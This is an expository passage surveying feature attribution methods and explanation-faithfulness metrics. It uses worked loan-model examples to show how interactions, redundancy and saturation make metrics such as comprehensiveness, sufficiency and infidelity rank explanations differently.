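# Disagreement among explanation faithfulness metrics in nonlinear models

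## Feature attributions and the metrics that score them

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it mattered to that output. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these numbers, and they often give different numbers for the same output. To choose among the methods, researchers have built metrics that score an attribution's faithfulness (sometimes called "fidelity"), which is how accurately it describes what the model does. Most of these metrics alter the input, measure how the output changes, and compare that change with what the attribution implies.

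The metrics also disagree, often ranking the same explanations in different orders on nonlinear models, which include neural networks and most other modern systems. This matters when someone uses an explanation as evidence about a model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction. An unfaithful explanation can lead the clinician to trust the model on the wrong grounds and the developer to fix the wrong thing.

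### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank scores loan applications on income, savings and length of credit history. The bank rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, and its model estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. That probability is the score, the model output that an explanation has to account for:

$$s = 0.10 + 0.35\,\text{income} + 0.05\,\text{savings} + 0.40\,(\text{savings}\times\text{history})$$

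An applicant with a value of 1 on every feature scores 0.90. The last term makes the model nonlinear. Savings alone add only 0.05 and a long credit history alone adds nothing, but having both adds a further 0.40. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the features have an interaction. A real credit model would have many more features and no formula simple enough to read, which is why people want explanations of it.

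An attribution for this applicant is a list of three numbers, say 0.35 for income, 0.25 for savings and 0.20 for history. A rationale names the important features without giving them numbers, such as "income" or "income and savings". Keeping only the *k* features with the highest numbers turns an attribution into a rationale.

Nearly everything that follows involves removing a feature. The model needs a value for every feature, so a removed feature's value is usually replaced with a stand-in, called the baseline. With a baseline of 0, removing savings lowers the applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.45. If the bank instead used a baseline of 0.5, perhaps because the average customer has that much, the same removal would lower the score only to 0.675. Neither figure is a mistake, because each compares the applicant with a different person.

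### How the main methods compute an attribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and give formulas for the methods below.

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline, leaves the others unchanged and records how far the score drops. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks, sliding a blank patch across the picture and noting the change at each position.

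Gradient times input multiplies a feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the feature moves very slightly. It takes little compute but depends on the model's slope at a single point. Sarpong and Commey show how this can mislead, using the function $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only about 0.034, so the method makes a decisive feature look nearly irrelevant.

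Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution for feature *i*. The attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

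LIME creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the attribution.

Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and measure how much the score changes with each switch. A feature's attribution is its average change over every possible order of switching. As with integrated gradients, the attributions sum to the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline. The exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for *d* features, so most Shapley explanations of large models are approximations.

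For the loan applicant, with a baseline of 0, the results are these:

| Method | Income | Savings | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LIME, equal weight on all eight on/off combinations | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

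Occlusion ranks savings first and integrated gradients ranks income first, though both are computed correctly. They differ only in how they assign the 0.40 that savings and history produce jointly. Removing either feature eliminates all of it, so occlusion attributes the full 0.40 to each, and its attributions add up to more than the score. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value split it evenly between the two features. LIME's ranking depends on its weighting. As the weighting shifts towards copies close to the applicant, its attributions for savings and history rise from 0.25 and 0.20 towards occlusion's 0.45 and 0.40, and savings eventually overtakes income.

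The baseline matters as much as the method. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no savings but an equally long credit history, integrated gradients gives income 0.35, savings 0.45 and credit history 0, so savings now ranks first. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that only multiplies two features, and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

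### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

An explanation that looks right to people is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model. A loan officer, for example, will probably find an attribution with income at the top sensible, whether or not the model relied on income. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) make this distinction in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. They write that overlap between a model's rationale and the human one measures plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on those words.

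An image attribution can look reasonable and still explain a network's decision badly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows a heatmap (an attribution drawn as a picture) that covers the whole of a handwritten 3. It is of little use as an explanation because the highlighted pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Similarly, if a network recognises an object by its background, an attribution that highlights the object will match the human annotation but misdescribe the network.

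For a trained network, there is usually no right answer to check attributions against. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) identifies the lack of access to the true rationale behind a prediction as a main obstacle to comparing the metrics themselves. Simple models are an exception. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a software benchmark for explanation methods, uses the model's own coefficients as the right answer for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

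Generating data in which only certain features determine the label may not provide a reliable answer key for a network's attributions, as Agarwal and colleagues explain. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A network trained on such data can base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution that correctly points to C and D would then fail the test, because the answer key lists the features that determine the labels, not the ones the network uses. Their own generator avoids this problem by making the features independent, but features in real data seldom are. Most metrics therefore test the model itself by perturbing its inputs.

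### What the metrics calculate

In the formulas below, $s(x)$ is the score of the original input, $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in set $S$ removed, $x^{S}$ is the input with only those features kept, and $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest attributions.

The oldest of these metrics come from image classification. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping, a procedure for binary images that flips pixels in order of their attributed importance and tracks the score. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour images by perturbing small regions, and summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

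$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big]$$

where $L$ is the number of removal steps; researchers then average the result over many images. If the attribution has found the features the model depends on, the score should collapse early, so a higher AOPC is better. Deletion and insertion curves, due to Petsiuk and colleagues, are close relatives. The deletion curve plots the score as features disappear in order of importance, and a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve starts from a baseline such as a heavily blurred image and restores features in the same order. There a larger area is better, since the most important features should bring the score back quickly.

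All three depend only on how an attribution ranks the features, so two attributions with the same ranking get the same result even if their values differ.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed a pair of metrics that score a rationale $R$. They took the pair from earlier work by Yu and colleagues, and the device of deleting the rationale to make a contrasting example from Zaidan and colleagues:

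$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after the evaluator deletes the rationale. Higher is better, because deleting what the model needed should make it less confident. Sufficiency is the drop after the evaluator deletes everything except the rationale. Lower is better, because a good rationale should support the prediction on its own. The name can mislead, since a low sufficiency value means that the rationale is sufficient. To apply either metric to an attribution, evaluators usually take the top *k* features as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible metrics and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

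Both are easy to compute for the loan applicant. Take *k* = 1. Integrated gradients yields the rationale "income" and occlusion yields "savings".

Deleting income leaves a score of 0.55, so the comprehensiveness of "income" is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Deleting savings leaves 0.45, so the comprehensiveness of "savings" is 0.45, and occlusion scores higher on this metric.

Keeping only income gives a score of 0.45, so its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. Keeping only savings gives a score of 0.15, because savings add almost nothing in this model without a credit history. Its sufficiency is therefore 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Lower sufficiency is better, so integrated gradients does much better on this metric.

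Other metrics use the actual numbers in an attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the attribution as a forecast. Draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I - [\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

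This is the mean squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. The formula leaves the choice of $I$ open. Yeh and colleagues list several options, including moving the whole input to a baseline, moving only a subset of features, and moving to a baseline with random noise added. They also warn that $\phi$ in this formula is an effect per unit of change in a feature, like a gradient, while integrated gradients and Shapley values are whole contributions, so one kind must be converted before the two are compared. In the loan example, each feature moves by 1 between the baseline and the applicant, so the conversion doesn't change the values.

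Faithfulness correlation, which Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, credit to Bhatt, Weller and Moura, relaxes the demand. It takes random subsets of *n* features, adds up the attributions within each subset, and correlates those sums with the drops in the score:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

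The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. An attribution whose values are all wrong by the same factor can still score 1, whereas infidelity would penalize that error. Ancona and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of correlation in work on a property called sensitivity-n.

The last two metrics are common for tables of data such as loan records. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, trace them to Dai and colleagues, though the current names come from OpenXAI. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little random noise to the top *k* features, holds the rest still, and averages the absolute change in the prediction. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) holds the top *k* still and adds noise to the rest:

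$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\,:\,\text{noise on top }k}\big[\,|s(x)-s(x')|\,\big] \qquad \text{PGU} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\,:\,\text{noise on the rest}}\big[\,|s(x)-s(x')|\,\big]$$

A higher PGI and a lower PGU are better. Agarwal and colleagues compute both for every possible *k* and report the area under the resulting curve, so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off. Unlike comprehensiveness and sufficiency, these metrics add only small noise, which keeps the altered applicant close to the real one, and they take the absolute value of the change in prediction, so a rise counts as much as a fall.

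### Comparing rankings, and choosing a method

Researchers measure how far two metrics agree by ranking the same set of explanations from best to worst under each metric and computing a rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks are useful here because the raw values of different metrics, such as an infidelity of 0.2 and a PGI of 0.2, are not comparable.

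The loan model has three possible one-feature rationales. Comprehensiveness ranks them savings (0.45), history (0.40), income (0.35). Sufficiency ranks them income (0.45), savings (0.75), history (0.80), with the lowest value first. Spearman's coefficient, the most common rank correlation, works from the difference $d$ between the two positions of each item:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\,(2^2+1^2+1^2)}{3\,(9-1)} = -0.5$$

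where $m$ is the number of items. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs instead. The two metrics order one pair alike (savings above history) and two pairs oppositely, which gives (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Barr and colleagues use both coefficients, and note that metrics which consistently measured faithfulness would show a correlation of 1.

Researchers apply the same statistic to explanations by comparing how two attributions rank the features. Sarpong and Commey cite *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) for a median correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, across six attribution methods and four tasks. This disagreement is why a metric is needed, since a bank's choice of method would hardly matter if the methods agreed.

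Which attribution method scores better depends on the metric. If the bank in the example judges by comprehensiveness at *k* = 1, it will adopt occlusion. Occlusion also does better on PGI at *k* = 1, because with small noise, a disturbance to savings moves the score about 0.45/0.35 times as much as an equal disturbance to income. Integrated gradients does better on sufficiency and on AOPC over the full removal order, where it leads by 0.488 to 0.425. AOPC and comprehensiveness both reward a large drop after removal, but they differ here because of what each method removes second. Occlusion removes savings and then history, and once savings have gone, removing history doesn't lower the score further. Integrated gradients removes income and then savings, which brings the score to its floor after two steps.

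None of this depends on the numbers chosen. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two metrics rank in opposite orders. The proof does not show how often such reversals occur on real models.

The choice of metric has legal consequences for lenders. A US creditor that denies an application must send the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. A bank that uses attributions to find the reasons for a denial therefore has to show that the attributions are faithful, and an auditor has to check. If two metrics rank different attributions as most faithful, the bank could defend either list of reasons by citing the metric that supports it. Barr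 and colleagues, who work at the US bank Capital One, wrote that the disagreement leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) examines which of the metrics people should trust.

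## Why one explanation can satisfy the metrics on a linear model but not on a nonlinear one

Shanklin and colleagues proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. If removing a feature means setting it to a baseline, this happens only on nonlinear models. Comparing two small models that give the same input the same score shows why.

### A linear model

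Suppose a model's score is

$$s = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$$

and the input is (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for every feature. The score is 7. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers it by 2, and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 3. Because the terms simply add up, removing several features lowers the score by the sum of their separate effects. The attribution (2, 2, 3) therefore predicts the drop exactly, whichever features an evaluator removes.

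The removal-based metrics agree on this model. Among one-feature rationales, $x_3$ has the highest comprehensiveness (3, against 2 for either of the others) and the best sufficiency, where lower is better (7 − 3 = 4, against 5). The explanation (2, 2, 3) has zero infidelity for any mix of removals.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would agree whatever the coefficients were. Comprehensiveness is the sum of the effects inside the rationale, and sufficiency is the sum of the effects outside it. They add up to the same total for every rationale (7 here), so the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness must have the lowest sufficiency. Deletion and insertion curves also agree, because each step lowers the deletion curve by as much as it raises the insertion curve.

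### A model with a redundant feature

Now change the way the model uses $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$s = 4\max(x_1, x_2) + 3x_3$$

A lender's model might behave like this if $x_1$ and $x_2$ stood for two guarantors and the second added nothing to the first. The score at (1, 1, 1) is still 7, but the drops are different:

| Features removed | Drop, linear model | Drop, guarantor model |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
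| $x_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 3 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 4 | 4 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 5 | 3 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 5 | 3 |
| all three | 7 | 7 |

An attribution has three numbers to match seven drops. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the only attribution that predicts every drop is (0, 0, 3). If the evaluator removes two at a time, the attribution must satisfy $\phi_1+\phi_2=4$, $\phi_1+\phi_3=3$ and $\phi_2+\phi_3=3$, and the only solution is (2, 2, 1). So $x_3$ goes from the most important feature to the least important, although the model, the input, the baseline and the formula for infidelity are the same. Neither attribution predicts the drop of 7 from removing all three features, because the attributions sum to 3 and 5.

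Comprehensiveness and sufficiency now disagree too. Among one-feature rationales, $x_3$ has the highest comprehensiveness, at 3 compared with 0 for $x_1$ or $x_2$. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ have better sufficiency, at 3 compared with 4 for $x_3$ (lower is better), because keeping only one of them leaves a score of 4, while keeping only $x_3$ leaves 3. Comprehensiveness here measures the effect of removing one feature, and sufficiency measures the effect of removing the other two.

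Among two-feature rationales, the pair $x_1, x_2$ has the highest comprehensiveness, but the best single feature is $x_3$. The top two features of a ranking always include the top one, so no ranking can do best at both sizes. The deletion and insertion curves also conflict. Removing features in the order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ gives the worst possible deletion curve, with an average score of 4.5, compared with 3.75 when $x_3$ is removed first. Restoring them in that same order gives the best possible insertion curve, with an average of 4.5, compared with 4.25 when $x_3$ is restored first.

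Choosing between real explanation methods runs into the same problem. For the guarantor model, occlusion gives (0, 0, 3). The Shapley values are (2, 2, 3), because $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the 4 equally. If the evaluator picks each single feature, or each pair, with equal probability, their infidelities are:

| Attribution | Single removals | Pair removals |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 5.33 |
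| Shapley (2, 2, 3) | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Occlusion is exact when one input is removed, but it misses the drop of 4 when both guarantors are removed. The Shapley values match that drop but overstate the drop from removing either guarantor alone. If the evaluator samples both kinds of removal, the two methods tie when exactly half of the samples are single removals. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the disagreement, because the formula defines the score for every altered input.

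### Why no single attribution fits every removal

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put the problem in general form with a property they call sensitivity-*n*. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly *n* features,

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})$$

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity-*n* when *n* is the total number of features, a property called completeness. Ancona and colleagues studied these two methods along with gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, the last two of which pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer. They proved that the five methods satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

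On a linear model with weights $a_i$ and a zero baseline, all five methods give each feature an attribution of $a_i x_i$, and the attributions for any set of features add up to the drop in output when that set is removed. For a nonlinear model, the proof takes two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's attribution to equal the effect of removing it alone, so the two attributions don't add up to the effect of removing both, and sensitivity-2 fails.

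The second half of the proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model contains such a pair. The score $x_1^2 + x_2$ is nonlinear but additive, so occlusion correctly predicts the effect of every removal. If the score depends on the maximum of three features, removing any two may change nothing, so the failure appears only at *n* = 3. A more exact condition is that the drop from removing any set of features equals the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Occlusion then satisfies sensitivity-*n* for all *n*, but no attribution does if the condition fails.

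Since most networks can't achieve perfect agreement, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two sides of the equation correlate, using 100 random sets for each *n*. The correlation for occlusion fell as *n* grew. A shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly was an exception that supports the theory. On that network, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every *n*. In a separate example with a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the score faster at first than removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients, but integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels. Ancona and colleagues suggest that many central pixels mattered little individually but a good deal together.

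Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution has the lowest possible infidelity. An equivalent way to write their answer is

$$\phi^{*}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[II^{\top}\big]\Big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[I\,\big(s(x)-s(x-I)\big)\Big]$$

where $I$ is the random perturbation, as before. This is ordinary least-squares regression of the drops on the perturbations. Setting the derivative of the infidelity to zero gives the formula. The result assumes that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ has an inverse, which means that the perturbations vary in enough directions to determine a number for each feature. If the evaluator only ever removes all the features together, the assumption fails, and every attribution with the right total is equally good.

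For a linear score with weights $w$, the drop is $w^\top I$, and the formula returns $w$ whatever the distribution of perturbations. For a nonlinear score, the distribution usually affects the result. In the guarantor model, the best attribution for an equal mix of single and pair removals is (1.2, 1.2, 2.2), and even that has an infidelity of 1.07. The evaluator's choice of mix also affects the ranking, since $x_3$ ranks first if single removals make up more than a quarter of the draws and last if they make up less.

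Several established methods are each best under some choice of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues show that occlusion is best when features are removed one at a time, and the gradient is best when features are changed one at a time by a tiny amount. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of removals. This weighting gives infinite weight to removing every feature at once, so the attributions must add up to the full drop. In the guarantor model, the other six removals then count equally, and requiring a total of 7 changes the best attribution from (1.2, 1.2, 2.2) to (2, 2, 3).

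Yeh and colleagues saw the same dependence with real networks. When they removed square patches of pixels from images of handwritten digits, an attribution optimised for square patches had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for integrated gradients. When they used the perturbations that correspond to Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. A low infidelity can therefore mean that the method and the metric use similar perturbations.

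A broader result covers explanations that are not linear. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that approximates the original model $s$ on inputs in some neighbourhood of $x$. They show that eight common methods fit this description and differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss $\ell$, the measure of error. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models allowed, and define

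$$d(s,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(s,g,x)$$

This is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. For the guarantor model, with absolute error and features between 0 and 1, it equals 1, because the formula $1+2x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ is never off by more than 1 and no other linear formula has a smaller maximum error.

Han and colleagues prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a largest error of at least $d(s,\mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. In their proof, the second neighbourhood is the set of points on a line from the input being explained to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The explanation's error at the far end of that line is at least $d(s,\mathcal{G})$, because every model in the class has an error at least that large somewhere.

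The theorem applies to any type of model and requires only that the loss be zero exactly when the explanation and the model match throughout the neighbourhood. If the original model belongs to the simple class, as a linear model does when the explanations are linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The drawback of this generality is that the bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody would ever test. The theorem also concerns the largest error, while most metrics average the error. It shows that an evaluator must choose a neighbourhood, but it does not establish that two metrics in common use will rank explanations differently.

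### When metrics disagree on linear models

Even on a linear model, metrics are guaranteed to agree only if they make the same kind of change to the input. Adding equal amounts of noise to each feature changes the model's output in proportion to the feature's weight. Removing a feature changes the output by the weight times the feature's value, assuming a baseline of zero. Han and colleagues find the same division among explanation methods on a linear model, where methods that use additive noise recover the weights and those that scale features or set them to zero recover the weights times the input.

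Ancona and colleagues have an example in which this reverses the order. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The investor has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The second ranks higher by weight (10 versus 1.05), but the first ranks higher by contribution (\$105,000 versus \$10,000). The weights show where another dollar would earn the most, and the contributions show where the predicted capital comes from.

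When measured by comprehensiveness, deleting the first investment causes by far the larger drop. When measured by PGI, with the same dollar amount of noise added to each investment, perturbing the second moves the prediction about nine and a half times as much as perturbing the first. Converting between weights and contributions solves the problem for infidelity but not for comprehensiveness and PGI, because those two depend on which feature ranks first. Making the noise proportional to each feature's value would make PGI agree with comprehensiveness.

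Researchers disagree about which quantity an explanation should report. Han and colleagues treat recovery of the weights as a basic check on a method, and for continuous data they recommend methods that pass it. In their experiments, the best-performing methods changed with the type of perturbation. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want an explanation to report the effect of a feature's presence.

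The choice affects how to interpret experiments on logistic regression, a common test case because its weights are visible. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, trained logistic models on three datasets and compared the rankings from several attribution methods with the ranking of the weights. The average rank correlation was 1.0 for the gradient on all three datasets and between 0.98 and 1.0 for LIME. For SHAP it was 0.17 on diabetes data, −0.07 on banknotes and 0.27 on breast-cancer data. Potyka and colleagues conclude that Shapley values can be highly misleading for continuous features.

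That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. On a roughly linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from a reference value, so the SHAP value changes sign when the feature falls below the reference. SHAP values can therefore correlate poorly with the weights simply because they measure contributions. OpenXAI also uses coefficients as its answer key for logistic regression, so it too favors explanations that report weights.

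Potyka and colleagues acknowledge a further complication with logistic regression. The model adds up the weighted features to get a total, called the logit, and passes it through an S-shaped function to get a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is not linear in the features, although the logit is. The weights therefore give the direction and order of the features' effects, but not the size of those effects on the probability.

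Suppose the linear score from the start of the section is a logit. A logit of 7 corresponds to a probability of 0.999. Removing the features one at a time lowers the probability by 0.006, 0.006 and 0.017, which adds up to 0.029, but removing all three together lowers it by 0.499. No attribution can now have zero infidelity for every combination of removed features, although (2, 2, 3) still does if the evaluator uses the logit as the score. The order of the features stays the same, because the S-shaped function that converts logits to probabilities always rises, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency still agree on the best rationale of each size.

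### Redundancy, joint conditions and saturation

The guarantor model is an example of redundancy, where one feature can stand in for another. The opposite case is a joint condition, where the model needs both features. The loan model's savings and credit history were like this. Replacing the maximum with a product gives a version that is easy to compare:

$$s = 4x_1x_2 + 3x_3$$

The score at (1, 1, 1) is again 7. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ now lowers the score by 4, and removing both also lowers it by 4.

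| Model | Exact for single removals | Exact for pair removals | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (2, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 3) |
| Redundancy | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 3) |
| Joint condition | (4, 4, 3) | (2, 2, 5) | (2, 2, 3) |

The joint condition reverses the pattern of the guarantor model. Removing features one at a time ranks $x_3$ last, while removing them in pairs ranks it first. $x_1$ or $x_2$ has the highest comprehensiveness but $x_3$ has the best sufficiency, so the two metrics disagree, as in the loan example.

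The Shapley values are (2, 2, 3) for all three models, so a reader cannot tell from them alone whether removing $x_1$ would lower the score by 2, 0 or 4. The values divide the score fairly in each case, but they are a reliable guide to the effect of removing a feature only for the linear model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) examines how large the errors must be when an explanation gives each feature a single number but the model depends on features jointly. For simple polynomials, such as the product of all the features, the paper adds up the prediction errors over every possible set of inserted or deleted features and derives lower bounds on the total. The computed bounds grew exponentially with the number of features. Part of that growth occurs because *d* features have $2^d$ subsets, so it doesn't imply that the error on a typical subset gets worse.

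Their remedy is to attribute importance to groups of features. You et al. prove that a polynomial with *m* terms needs at most *m* groups for zero error. In the joint-condition model, attributing 4 to the group $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and 3 to $x_3$ predicts the score for every set of features that an evaluator might insert, provided that the group's 4 counts only when both members are present. The guarantor model needs four groups: 4 for each guarantor alone, −4 for the pair and 3 for $x_3$. The right groups are difficult to choose, and the errors return if the groups do not match the way the model combines features.

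Saturation happens when a score approaches a ceiling and further evidence has little effect. It can make the features of an additive model redundant. For example, the score $\min(4,\,4x_1+4x_2)$ equals $4\max(x_1,x_2)$ when each feature is 0 or 1, because either feature is enough to reach the ceiling. The logistic model with a probability of 0.999 is a milder case, where removing one feature has little effect as long as the others keep the probability near 1.

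Saturation can also make noise-based and removal-based metrics disagree when only one feature is involved. In that case there are no interactions, so removal-based metrics agree with each other. But the function $1-e^{-5x}$, for which gradient times input understated a decisive feature, barely changes when noise shifts $x$ slightly around 1, and falls from about 0.99 to 0 when an evaluator sets $x$ to 0.

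An evaluator could try to avoid these problems with very small perturbations, since a smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance. Potyka and colleagues prove that for a differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only attribution whose prediction error shrinks faster than the perturbation itself. However, the agreement holds only close to the input. Their example is a detector that flags values far from zero in either direction. Its probability is 0.56 at −0.5, falls to 0.50 at 0 and rises to 0.73 at 1, so neither a positive nor a negative attribution describes the whole range. Likewise, the gradient at a saturated input would poorly predict the effect of removing a feature.

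For removal-based metrics, redundancy and joint conditions matter most, because they can reverse the order of the features. Logistic saturation distorts the sizes of the effects but does not change the order of the features' weighted contributions. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between removal and noise, especially when only some features have saturated.

### Interactions and regional explanations

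Redundancy and joint conditions are interactions, and interactions also make explanation methods disagree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, show this by splitting a model into a constant, a separate function for each feature, and terms for the interactions of two or more features. They compare SHAP with partial dependence, which keeps one feature at its actual value and averages over reference values for the rest, and permutation importance, which replaces one feature and keeps the rest.

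The methods treat the separate functions the same way and differ only in how they handle the interaction terms. Partial dependence leaves them out, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, and permutation importance gives each of those features the full amount. In the guarantor model with a baseline of 0, each guarantor has a separate effect of 4 and the interaction term is −4. The attribution for $x_1$ is therefore 4 under partial dependence, 2 under SHAP and 0 under permutation importance.

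All three methods give the same answer if the model has no interactions, so they can disagree only if it does. Laberge and colleagues point out that the methods therefore agree on any additive model, even a nonlinear one. The result also applies to two of the metrics. With a single baseline, the comprehensiveness of a one-feature rationale is the feature's permutation attribution, and its sufficiency is the total drop minus the feature's partial-dependence attribution. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can therefore rank single features differently only if the model has interactions.

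Laberge and colleagues try to reduce the disagreement by dividing the inputs into regions where interactions are weak. Their simplest example is a model that returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least 0 and returns $x_2$ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, the three methods disagree strongly about the importance of $x_1$. An algorithm searches for the split with the least interaction and divides the data at $x_1 = 0.02$, very close to the true boundary. Within each region the model is almost linear and the methods agree closely.

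They then tested the idea on random forests and gradient-boosted trees (both of which combine many decision trees) trained on six real datasets. Splitting on interactions reduced disagreement more than random splits did, and more than an ordinary decision tree fitted to the model's output did, even though that tree made the attributions smaller. Smaller attributions differ by smaller amounts even when the methods are no closer to agreeing on what is important.

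Across a whole dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among the features and SHAP ranked it fourth, while partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree that Laberge and colleagues fitted to the data split first on this feature. The regional explanations showed demand peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference that a single importance score for "working day" could not capture.

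Regional explanations are harder to read because the reader has to understand the regions and then a separate explanation for each. Laberge and colleagues consider this added difficulty necessary. The regions also change the comparison, since the reference values now come only from similar inputs. If every applicant in a region has the second guarantor, the guarantor model reduces to $4+3x_3$ and the disagreement disappears, but the explanation no longer shows what would happen if both guarantors were missing. The experiments compared explanation methods, so they don't show how much the regions would improve agreement among the faithfulness metrics used on neural networks.

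## How far the metrics disagree in experiments

Small formulas show that metrics can disagree, but not how often they do with trained models. Several research groups have tested this by scoring the same explanations with several metrics and comparing the rankings. The results range from strong agreement to nearly reversed rankings, depending largely on how the metrics alter the input and which explanations are compared.

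### Three metrics on tabular data

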